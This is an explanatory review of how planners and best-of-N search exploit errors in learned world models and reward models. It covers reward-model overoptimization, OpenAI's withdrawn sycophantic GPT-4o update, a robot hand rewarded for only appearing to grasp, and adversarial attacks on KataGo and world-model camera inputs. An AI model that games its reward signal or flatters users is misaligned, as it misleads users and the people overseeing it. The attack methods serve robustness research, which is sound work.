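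Agrawal and colleagues used data from the planner's own plans, but they didn't train a comparison model on an equal amount of random data. The gain on PointMaze could therefore have come from additional data of any kind or from further training. Tian and colleagues controlled for further training when they compared original and corrected labels, but both models learned from the same trajectories, so the comparison can't show whether trajectories from the planner would have been more useful.

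A better test would retrain copies of one model on equal numbers of trajectories, some copies on the planner's plans and others on random actions. It would then compare their errors on ordinary data and their adversarial rates under new searches of 30 and 60 rounds. If the copies were equally accurate on ordinary data but the planner failed less often with the copies trained on its plans, average accuracy would be an inadequate measure of safety. None of the experiments described here includes this comparison.

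### Penalising disagreement between models

Developers can discourage the planner from relying on the model where it may be wrong, instead of repairing the model. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, did this for policies that learn inside a world model from a fixed dataset. Both measure uncertainty by the disagreement between several models. As Bhamidipaty and colleagues summarise them, MOPO subtracts a penalty proportional to the disagreement from the predicted reward, and MOReL ends an imagined run once the uncertainty passes a threshold.

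Suppose five models score the mail robot's route through the glass panel. Four predict a trip of 10 metres, for a score of −10, and one predicts trouble, for a score of −120. The average is −32, which is still better than the door route's −40. But the standard deviation is 44, and subtracting it lowers the panel route's score to −76, so the robot uses the door. With a threshold of 30 metres, MOReL would end the imagined run at the panel. If all five models predict 10 metres, however, the disagreement is zero and the robot drives into the glass under either method.

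Neither method makes the model more accurate. Any gain comes from changing which plans score well, and a planner that gets past the penalty still encounters the same errors. In Tian and colleagues' tests on Wall, a disagreement penalty raised the success rate by only about half as much as correcting the labels did.

A 2021 successor, COMBO, dropped the uncertainty estimate and directly lowered the value of unfamiliar states and actions. Some recent planners for image-based world models apply a narrower test by checking the plan for internal contradictions.

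### Penalising plans that contradict their own predictions

Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) observe in *ACID* that a planner usually scores only the predicted end of a plan, so the steps before it can be unrealistic without affecting the score. ACID therefore checks every step, much like the later round-trip check. An extra network, called an inverse dynamics model, estimates each action from the predicted states. The planner then adds any mismatch between the estimated and planned actions to the plan's cost, with a weight that adapts to the scale of the costs.

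For example, if a plan tells the mail robot to move forward one metre but the model predicts a jump of three, the second network will estimate an action of about three metres and the plan will incur a penalty. The check would probably miss a predicted move through the glass panel, because that move looks like any other short move forward and the estimated action would match the planned one.

Seo and colleagues report that ACID consistently improved planning across four world models and six tasks, including navigation and handling soft objects. It also matched the ordinary planner's accuracy with much less computation. ACID doesn't change the world model, so the gain can't come from a lower average error.

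Tian and colleagues tested ACID's penalty with their own network and the weights that Seo and colleagues reported. The table gives success rates for CEM with and without the penalty.

| Task | One plan, CEM alone | One plan, with penalty | Replanning, CEM alone | Replanning, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 64% | 88% | 76% |
| Cube | 64% | 71% | 70% | 75% |
| TwoRoom | 77% | 78% | 85% | 83% |

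On Wall, the penalty helped a lot when the agent executed a single plan but hurt performance when it could replan. It probably did harm because many sequences of five actions connect the same two states, which is why Tian and colleagues' own round-trip check compares only sums. If the planned moves are 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3, a network given only the start and end states can at best infer that the moves add up to 10 and predict five moves of 2. The penalty then counts four mismatches in a good plan. These results come from the developers of a rival method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

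The round-trip check also provides the best evidence on how such penalties work. With the check, 80% of the predicted difference in cost between two candidates was real after 20 rounds of search on Wall, compared with 44% without it. The planner was selecting less for error, even though the model was no more accurate. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of rounds, success with the check went from 79% to 82% on Cube and from 81% to 80% on TwoRoom. Success fell substantially only on Wall, where the model still contained the wrong labels.

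### Changing the gradients that the planner follows

Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, keep the model unchanged and restrict how the planner can use it. Their planner, GRASP, adjusts the intermediate states of a plan as well as its actions. It begins with a rough line of states from the start to the goal and penalises each step that differs from the model's prediction. This lets it work on all the steps at once and find detours, which are important in long tasks where the robot must first move away from the goal.

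It also gives the planner a new way to exploit the model. Psenka and colleagues took three states far from the goal and changed each slightly in the direction that most reduced the predicted distance. The model then predicted that the agent would reach the goal in one step without doing anything. In *GRASP*, a set of conference slides, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues explain that a state consists of many numbers, and that real states occupy only a small part of the space of possible ones. A small step away from that part can change the prediction completely. Actions consist of few numbers, and the training data cover them much better.

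GRASP therefore ignores how changing a state would improve the model's next prediction. It still adjusts actions by gradients, but it moves each state towards what the model predicts from the previous state, with some random noise. On PushT with plans of 40 steps, this restriction raised success from 46.6% to 59.0%. CEM reached 61.4% on the same task, but GRASP did better on longer plans, succeeding 10.4% of the time at 80 steps compared with 2.8% for CEM.

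Psenka and colleagues prove that a smooth objective cannot both leave out these state gradients and have its best solutions be consistent with the model. GRASP therefore still uses the gradients some of the time, taking 25 ordinary gradient steps through the predicted states after every 100 noisy adjustments. Without those steps, its success rate was 1.6%.

GRASP solves more problems with an unchanged model, so the gain cannot come from lower average error. It is also not just the result of a weaker search. It is unclear whether GRASP exploits the model's errors less, because Psenka and colleagues state that all their metrics measure success "under the learned world model". This appears to mean that a plan that succeeds only because of the model's errors would still count as a success. The slides also list higher success rates with other models, including 70% against CEM's 38% on Reacher,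 but do not include the measurement method. Settling the question would require executing GRASP's plans and comparing the results with the model's predictions.

### The cost of caution

Pessimism can also make the mail robot miss a real short cut. Suppose the route through an unused service corridor is 25 metres long, and the five models' predictions are correct on average but disagree by 30 metres. With the penalty, the corridor scores −55 and the door route still scores −40, so the robot travels 15 metres further than necessary on every trip. It also never collects the data that would remove the disagreement.

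In Tian and colleagues' experiments, clipping actions to the range of the training data cut the adversarial rate on TwoRoom from 7% to 1%, but success also fell from 77% to 70%. The planner lost fewer of the solutions it found but solved fewer problems overall, presumably because some good plans needed larger actions. A low adversarial rate is therefore not enough to show that a remedy works.

The round-trip check also tended to lower success where the planner already had little trouble. With DINO-WM, success fell from 100% to 92% on PointMaze and from 92% to 88% on PushT. These are losses of four and two problems out of 50, so chance could explain either. But across fourteen combinations of model, task and planner, the check helped more where the adversarial rate was higher. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring that rate first and not adding the check to planners that are already sound.

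COPlanner, a method from 2023, was designed to reduce this drawback for systems that can still collect data. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty when a policy practises inside the model and adds a bonus for uncertainty when the system explores the real world. The mail robot would avoid the service corridor on simulated trips but seek it out on real ones, and soon learn that it is a short cut. The bonus would also send the robot to the glass panel if its models made different predictions about what happens there, so the method is suitable only where a collision would be acceptable.

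## Learned reward models under search, in experiments and in a deployed product

The planners in the last two sections searched for plans using models that predict what happens next. Developers of language models more often search for answers that get a high score from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. This kind of search also favours errors that raise the score, but the true score is harder to find out.

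### Picking the best of N answers

The simplest such search is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers, where N is the search budget, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the reward model only re-ranks finished answers and plays no part in training. The language model could therefore have written any of these answers on its own, and a developer who finds that N is too large can lower it without retraining the model.

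Reinforcement learning instead uses the score to adjust the language model's weights. After many adjustments, the model may write answers it would almost never have produced before. Undoing this requires restoring earlier weights.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring the harm from either method requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

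They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the original distribution of answers and the optimised one. For best-of-N this needs no experiment. The winner's rank has density N · u^(N−1), as in the earlier section on statistics, and the average logarithm of that density is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 100, this gives 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62. For N = 60,000, it gives 10.0. Gao and colleagues used the square root of this number, which they called d. It is 1.90 for the best of 100 answers and 3.16 for the best of 60,000.

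In their experiments, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Two formulas fit the results well:

- for best-of-N, gold score = d · (α − β · d);
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d · (α − β · log d).

The starting score is zero, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N, the gold score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150, and drops to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The largest search is worse than the best of 10 but still better than taking a single answer. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

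The earlier worked example showed that independent, normally distributed errors could not cause this decline. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding extra length even when it no longer improves the answer.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. They looked more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Penalizing KL did not improve the gold score at any given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward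 Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4 judging quality.

One riddle from the 2022 experiment shows a weakness of using the gold model as a stand-in for human judgment. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore rated a strange answer above the right one, and this counts as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any difference between the labels and what people really want.

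### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With larger proxies, the gold score rose higher and declined less, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially.

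Gao and colleagues also tested whether two proxies with the same validation loss hold up equally well under search, even if they differ in size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this at N = 1,000. If this holds, developers can learn a good deal about how a reward model will behave under search from its accuracy on ordinary answers. Its errors would then look more like ordinary inaccuracy than those of the world models described earlier, for which average accuracy was often a poor guide.

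Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined the effect of data more closely, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score reached by any N up to 8,192. Their theory treats the true quality of answers as normally distributed with standard deviation σ. No method can then gain more than

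σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

Suppose p is 0.01. With 3,000 comparisons, the data term is 4.1, and best-of-N reaches this divergence at N ≈ 165. A larger search cannot raise the limit, but it can make the result worse. With 300,000 comparisons, the data term is 8.7 and the corresponding N is about 16,000. With a hundred times as much data, the limit on the gain stops rising at an N about a hundred times as large, but the limit is only 45% higher.

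The measured peaks followed this slow growth closely, even when a third of the labels were flipped at random. But for the smallest proxy, the researchers could not distinguish growth with √(log M) from growth with log M. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the gain and does not predict how far quality falls after the peak.

### When a larger N hurts

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how the loss from best-of-N depends on the reward model's average error. Let ε² be its mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. The squared error on the chosen answer is at most the sum of the squared errors on all N answers, which averages N · ε², so the error on the chosen answer averages at most √N · ε. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for 100 answers and 1, the largest error possible, for 10,000.

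A small N has its own cost, because the language model may not write any good answers. This depends on coverage, which here means how often the language model itself produces good answers. Huang and colleagues measure it with a number C that is larger when coverage is poorer. If 1% of the model's answers are correct and the ideal policy writes only correct ones, C is 100. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the total loss is at most about

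C/N + √N · ε.

The two terms are equal at N = (C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, N is about 460 answers and each term is about 0.22. Huang and colleagues prove that for any N there are cases in which best-of-N loses about √N · ε, apart from logarithmic factors. These cases are specially constructed, and a given reward model may do much better.

The paper proposes an alternative to best-of-N that spreads the choice over several high-scoring answers. It sets a threshold and chooses each answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds that threshold. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the caution setting is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.65, so the method aims to pick the first answer 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%. At this setting, if the average score is above 0.1, no answer becomes more than about ten times as likely as it was originally. The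 method would therefore return an overrated answer that the language model writes once in 10,000 times at most about 0.1% of the time, however many answers are sampled. Plain best-of-10,000 would return it 63% of the time if it had the highest score.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy for the best of 8,192 answers, compared with a single answer.

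| Reward model | Parameters | School maths (GSM8K) | Maths and chemistry (MMLU) | Advanced maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

Only the weakest reward model made accuracy worse, and only its loss on GSM8K is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. Accuracy with this model on GSM8K rose at first and then fell as N grew. The cautious method turned the 5.6% loss on GSM8K into a 0.9% gain, but it usually made little difference with the better reward models. The researchers reported its results at the best caution setting, which favors the method. The table shows gains for the stronger models at N = 8,192, but accuracy may have been higher at a smaller N.

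### Reward models that held up

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as inevitable that true reward rises and then falls under a broad class of methods, including best-of-N. Experiments do not always show the fall at the search budgets tested. *Whether or Where?* proves that true reward can fall under search only if the average true reward at a given score drops somewhere as the score rises, and its tests found few declines.

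In one test, a language model wrote 256 answers to each problem in two maths collections, and four reward models scored them. Only a reward model that saw the answers without the questions produced a statistically clear decline in accuracy as the number of answers to choose from grew. On one collection, its accuracy peaked with 4 answers and had fallen by six percentage points with 256. The decline disappeared when the researchers put a placeholder where the question belonged, so the cause seems to have been the unfamiliar input format and not simply the missing information.

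In public data covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. The dataset has only 32 answers per question, so it can't show what would happen in a search over thousands of answers.

Comparing pairs is the usual way to test a reward model, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* shows what such a test can predict. Going from one answer to two improves accuracy exactly when the reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one more than half the time. For large N, the spread of the scores matters more. In the case described earlier, with normally distributed scores that vary more for wrong answers, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

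N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the reward model ranks 73% of pairs correctly, and wrong answers catch up at about N = 3,000. If it is 1.5, the reward model still ranks 71% of pairs correctly, but wrong answers catch up at about N = 7. Two reward models that perform almost equally well in ordinary tests can therefore behave very differently under search.

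Real reward models may differ less in this way. In *Whether or Where?*, ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as a test of the top of the ranking at predicting where a limit on N would help. Together with the 2022 evidence on validation loss, this suggests that ordinary accuracy is a useful guide to how reward models behave under best-of-N, though the formula shows that it isn't a guarantee.

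### Verifiers that guide a solution step by step

In mathematical reasoning, a search can score partial solutions as well as finished answers, using a reward model called a verifier. Some verifiers predict whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, and others predict whether the latest step is correct. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a version in which a language model writes, for example, 64 possible first steps. The search keeps the 8 that the verifier scores highest, the language model continues each of them in 8 ways, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. This resembles the cross-entropy method more than best-of-N does, because each round builds on the candidates that the verifier scored highest in the previous one.

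Yu and colleagues compared this search with generating the same number of solutions independently, counting a problem as solved if at least one solution was correct. With one solution, search did much better, by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. With 32 solutions, search did worse in every setting, by about 5 to 10 points on GSM8K and 20 to 30 on the harder MATH problems. The gap was wider on problems from a difficulty level absent from the training data.

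In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that used the first type of verifier, the language model had produced partial solutions that could have led to the correct answer, but at some step the verifier discarded them all.

The search solved more problems as the number of solutions grew, but it improved more slowly than independent sampling. The way the researchers counted successes also favors independent sampling, since a user with 32 different solutions still has to find the correct one. A second experiment gives a stronger sign of harm. The search kept 8 partial solutions but chose them from more and more candidates, which did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

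In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that as reasoning gets deeper, partial solutions that cannot succeed become more likely to receive a very high score by chance. Their method chooses partial solutions that would still score well if the scores were wrong by plausible amounts. Without retraining, it improved on ordinary verifier-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

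### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

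OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

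Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

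Two explanations fit this account. The reward signal may have predicted users' ratings correctly, in which case OpenAI chose a bad target, because people sometimes reward flattery. Or the reward signal may have overestimated how much users would like extreme flattery, and training exploited this error. The trial with users favours the first explanation, since they liked the trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also supports the first explanation in theory. It assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data and attributes sycophancy to people's preferences rather than a failure to model them.

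But neither the trial nor the theory rules out that reward-model errors made the problem worse. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison that would isolate the effect of each. To separate the explanations, it would have to collect new ratings for the answers that the reward signal scored highest. Ratings that matched the scores would mean the target was wrong, while much lower ratings would mean training had selected for error. OpenAI would also have to train versions with the same signals for different lengths of time, to see whether the gap between predicted and actual ratings grew.

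### Wrong about wishes or wrong about facts

A reward model can be trained on the wrong target, a problem with no close equivalent in a world model. If the mail robot's model predicts a clear path through the glass panel, one collision proves it wrong. People's judgements are the usual check on a reward model, but they can be mistaken. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people giving the feedback judged by appearances, so a reward model could have predicted their choices perfectly and still rewarded the wrong behaviour. More feedback of the same kind would not have corrected the error.

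The results on math problems apply more directly to world models because whether an answer is correct is a matter of fact. They support the idea that search can do harm by selecting for a model's errors, and that a more accurate model can withstand more search. The size of the effect is harder to transfer because best-of-N chooses among independent answers from an unchanged language model, while a planner such as CEM can reach much more unusual candidates. A reward model for finished answers also makes only one prediction per answer, so its errors don't build up from step to step as a world model's do.

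Retraining on the results of the search should help with both kinds of model. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh human comparisons and retraining the reward model between rounds. Splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds would raise the final gold score by β · d · log k, if the constants stay the same. They did not test this prediction. Even if it holds, the new comparisons only bring the reward model closer to the labels. For GPT-4o, fresh thumbs-up ratings could have corrected a signal that overestimated users' taste for flattery, but they would also have reinforced any flattery that users really liked.

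## Experiments with an outside attacker

The searches described so far were for good plans or good answers, and they turned up errors incidentally. Security researchers search for errors deliberately, and they have caused failures in models that perform extremely well on average. Whether their results apply to planners depends on how much a planner's search differs from an attacker's.

### Planner and attacker compared

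The table compares the CEM planner on the Wall task with two kinds of outside attacker. One is a program that researchers trained to beat KataGo, a Go-playing AI. The other alters the images that a robot's camera sends to its world model. (A GPU-day is one day of work by one graphics processor.)

| | CEM planner on Wall | Program trained to beat KataGo | Attacker who alters images |
|---|---|---|---|
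| Goal | Low predicted cost | Winning the game | Low reward for the robot |
| Knowledge of the model | Its predictions | Its output for any position, but not its weights | Everything, including its weights |
| What it can change | The planned actions | Its own moves | Every pixel, by a small amount |
| Number of tries | 9,000 candidates per plan | As many games as fit into 2,223 GPU-days | Often several adjustments per image, over many test runs |

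The planner has about as much information about the model as an outside attacker would. It can query the model freely, and gradient planners use much the same calculations as an attacker who has the weights.

An attacker and a planner differ more in their goals. An attacker wants a real failure and can check whether it got one. The planner has only predicted scores until it acts, and it exploits an error only if the error raises a plan to the top of the ranking. Suppose the mail robot's model represents an open stairwell as a corridor and predicts a safe 60-metre trip through it. The planner will still choose the 40-metre route through the door. An attacker could block the door so that the planner sends the robot down the stairs.

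A planner is also limited to situations that the robot's own movements can produce, while an attacker who alters images can show the model pictures that would never come from a real building.

### A weak player that beat a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo is itself a planner that explores possible continuations from the current position, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win. The network is a learned value model, but KataGo applies the rules of the game exactly, so it needs no learned world model. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself.

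In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat the Go program KataGo using only legal moves. The first won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game. Training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A simple rule against passing too early stopped this attack completely.

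The second adversary was trained with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting, yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo incorrectly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

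In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later Go experiments, KataGo's developer, David Wu, wrote that ring-shaped groups are rare in KataGo's games against itself, so the network had too few examples to learn them well. Self-play may also have helped hide the flaw. Both sides used the same network, so the player who could have captured the ring also judged it safe and had little reason to attack it. The adversary had its own network, which learned from the results of real games that the attack worked. The error almost never came up in ordinary play, but it decided nearly every game against the adversary, which steered towards it each time.

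More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. Its win rate fell to 82% when KataGo searched a million positions per move and 72% when it searched ten million, with 50 games in each test. At the higher setting, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. On Wall, longer search made the planner worse. Search probably helps KataGo because it looks ahead using the true rules, so a deep enough search reaches the capture itself and corrects the value estimate. The planner on Wall looks ahead using wrong predictions, and searching longer doesn't correct them.

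Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The table gives the results for attacks on ring-shaped groups, with Wang and colleagues' results for comparison. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*.

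| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

As a first defence, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions with ring-shaped groups. This made KataGo almost immune to the original adversary, but not to new versions of it. Another adversary exploited an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did less well against longer searches.

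For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last one still won 42% of its games when KataGo used a long search. They also trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the defended program's compute. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder.

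For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's type of network cannot handle large rings because it builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program had the same weakness, and they suspect that self-play training is the cause.

In the nine-round experiment, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training defenders to fix known ones. Wu's comment suggests why fixing one attack doesn't prevent others. Ring-shaped groups can lead to a vast number of different fights, and each attacker settles on one or two of them. Retraining a world model on a planner's failed plans could have the same problem, because the new data may correct one false shortcut and leave many similar ones.

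Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in another two-player game. Two population-based methods, League and PSRO, generally produced policies that were harder to exploit than one that had trained alone. But when each policy was fixed and a new opponent was trained against it, the opponent eventually won more than half the time.

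### Ordinary errors in unlikely directions

Research on image classifiers offers an argument that attacks only reveal ordinary errors. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford et al., 2019) argues that such images must exist if the classifier sometimes errs on images with random noise.

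The reason is geometric. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong when the noise added to each number is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat near the photograph, it is only 2.33σ away, because a normal draw exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The noise moves the image much further, by about σ · √150,528 = 388σ, but nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary and doesn't change the answer. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary can cause an error by moving it less than a hundredth as far.

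The argument doesn't depend much on the boundary being flat. For an error region of any other shape with the same 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. The argument applies to most photographs only if the errors aren't confined to a few difficult ones, and Ford and colleagues found errors in the noise around most of their test images, even with models trained on noise.

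If they are right, attacks and random noise reveal the same errors, and the attacker is much better at finding them. But even cutting the error rate on noisy copies from 1% to one in a billion would move a flat boundary only from 2.33σ to 6σ away from the image, so the attacker would still need to move the image just a small fraction of the distance that noise does. No test on random samples of practical size could confirm such a low error rate.

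Later evidence is mixed. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial classification task in which they could approximate training on unlimited data. The ordinary errors that remained lay close to the true border between the classes, where people also find the images difficult. Adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes, which counts against treating the two kinds of error as the same. However, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared when the researchers allowed only images that the task could produce. Training with random noise had a similar effect. The errors that survived were again near the true border. Most of the difference between adversarial and ordinary errors therefore came from unrealistic images.

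Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that anyone who studies a set of attack rules as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. The Go experiments easily meet this standard, since anyone can download KataGo, practise against it and play only legal moves. A planner meets it without a hostile attacker, because it has access to the model and searches it for high-scoring plans every time it acts.

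### World models with altered camera images

Several research groups tested world models against attackers in 2026. The attacker slightly changes the images the model receives but leaves the robot and its surroundings unchanged. Most of these attackers know the model's weights, which makes the tests demanding, but attackers of most real robots are unlikely to have this knowledge.

Random changes to an agent's input images do much less damage than optimised changes of the same size. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four agents, each with a policy trained inside a world model, on 20 simulated control tasks. The most robust, R2-Dreamer, had a 98% success rate on its robot-arm tasks with unaltered images. Averaged over changes of different sizes, that rate fell to 87% with random noise and to between 47% and 65% with the five kinds of optimised change. Zhang and colleagues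 conclude that sensitivity to poor images doesn't fully explain the failures. But the geometry also predicts such a gap for a model with ordinary errors, so the result doesn't settle the question of continuity.

The damage also depends on how hard the attacker searches. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from earlier attempts which attack settings to try next. On 26 Atari games, it caused a normalised reward loss of 1.03, compared with 0.45 for random settings. On 20 control tasks, the losses were 0.68 and 0.35. A developer who tested only random settings would have thought the models much safer than they were.

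Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, studied how such attacks affect planning and evaluation. In one test, R2-Dreamer's world model scored two action sequences, one suited to the robot's real situation and one suited to a different situation. On a reaching task with the real image, the right sequence scored 18.6 on average and the wrong one 6.0. With an altered image, the averages were 2.6 and 11.1, and the wrong sequence scored higher in 90% of cases. On two other tasks, it scored higher in 77% and 63% of cases. Attacks meant only to disrupt the model also sharply reduced planning success with DINO-WM and LeWM.

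The most effective defence tested was retraining the image encoder to give nearly the same features for an image and its altered copies. After this retraining, the wrong sequence won in only 7% to 15% of cases in the test with two action sequences. Planning success with DINO-WM and LeWM returned almost to normal. The protection was less complete for Cosmos 3, a large model trained on data from real robots.

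Retraining the predictor, the part that works out what happens next, barely helped and made planning worse on unaltered images. Rathbun and colleagues prove that this cannot be enough. If an altered image of the glass panel gives the mail robot's model exactly the same features as an image of the open door, the predictor has to make the same prediction for both, which will be wrong for one of them. For the same reason, the attacks still worked on a version of DINO-WM whose predictor had already been adversarially trained.

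In Zhang and colleagues' tests, simpler defences such as compressing or smoothing the images recovered part of the lost performance, but much less when the attacker took the defences into account. Unaltered images helped the agents recover. When the attacker could change only every fourth image, the agents performed about as well on four tasks as they did with random noise. Replanning helps planners recover in the same way.

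### From attackers to planners

The attacks prove that models with excellent average performance can have serious flaws and that a deliberate search can find them. They don't show that a planner working on its own task would reach the same flaws, and KataGo is a counterexample. Its weakness survived over 15,000 GPU-days of self-play, even though each side stood to gain from the other's mistakes. Go players had also used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did.

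The results with altered images apply even less to planning, because a planner controls only the robot's movements and so searches a much smaller space. A plan on the Wall task is 25 movements in a plane, or 50 numbers. If random changes to a plan caused an error 1% of the time, and the boundary between plans with and without errors were flat, the nearest error would be about a third as far away as the random changes reach, compared with less than a hundredth for the photograph. Directed search therefore has less of an advantage over random testing, although the advantage grows with longer plans and more joints to control. This is consistent with the Wall result, where executing a few ordinary actions would probably have revealed the error.

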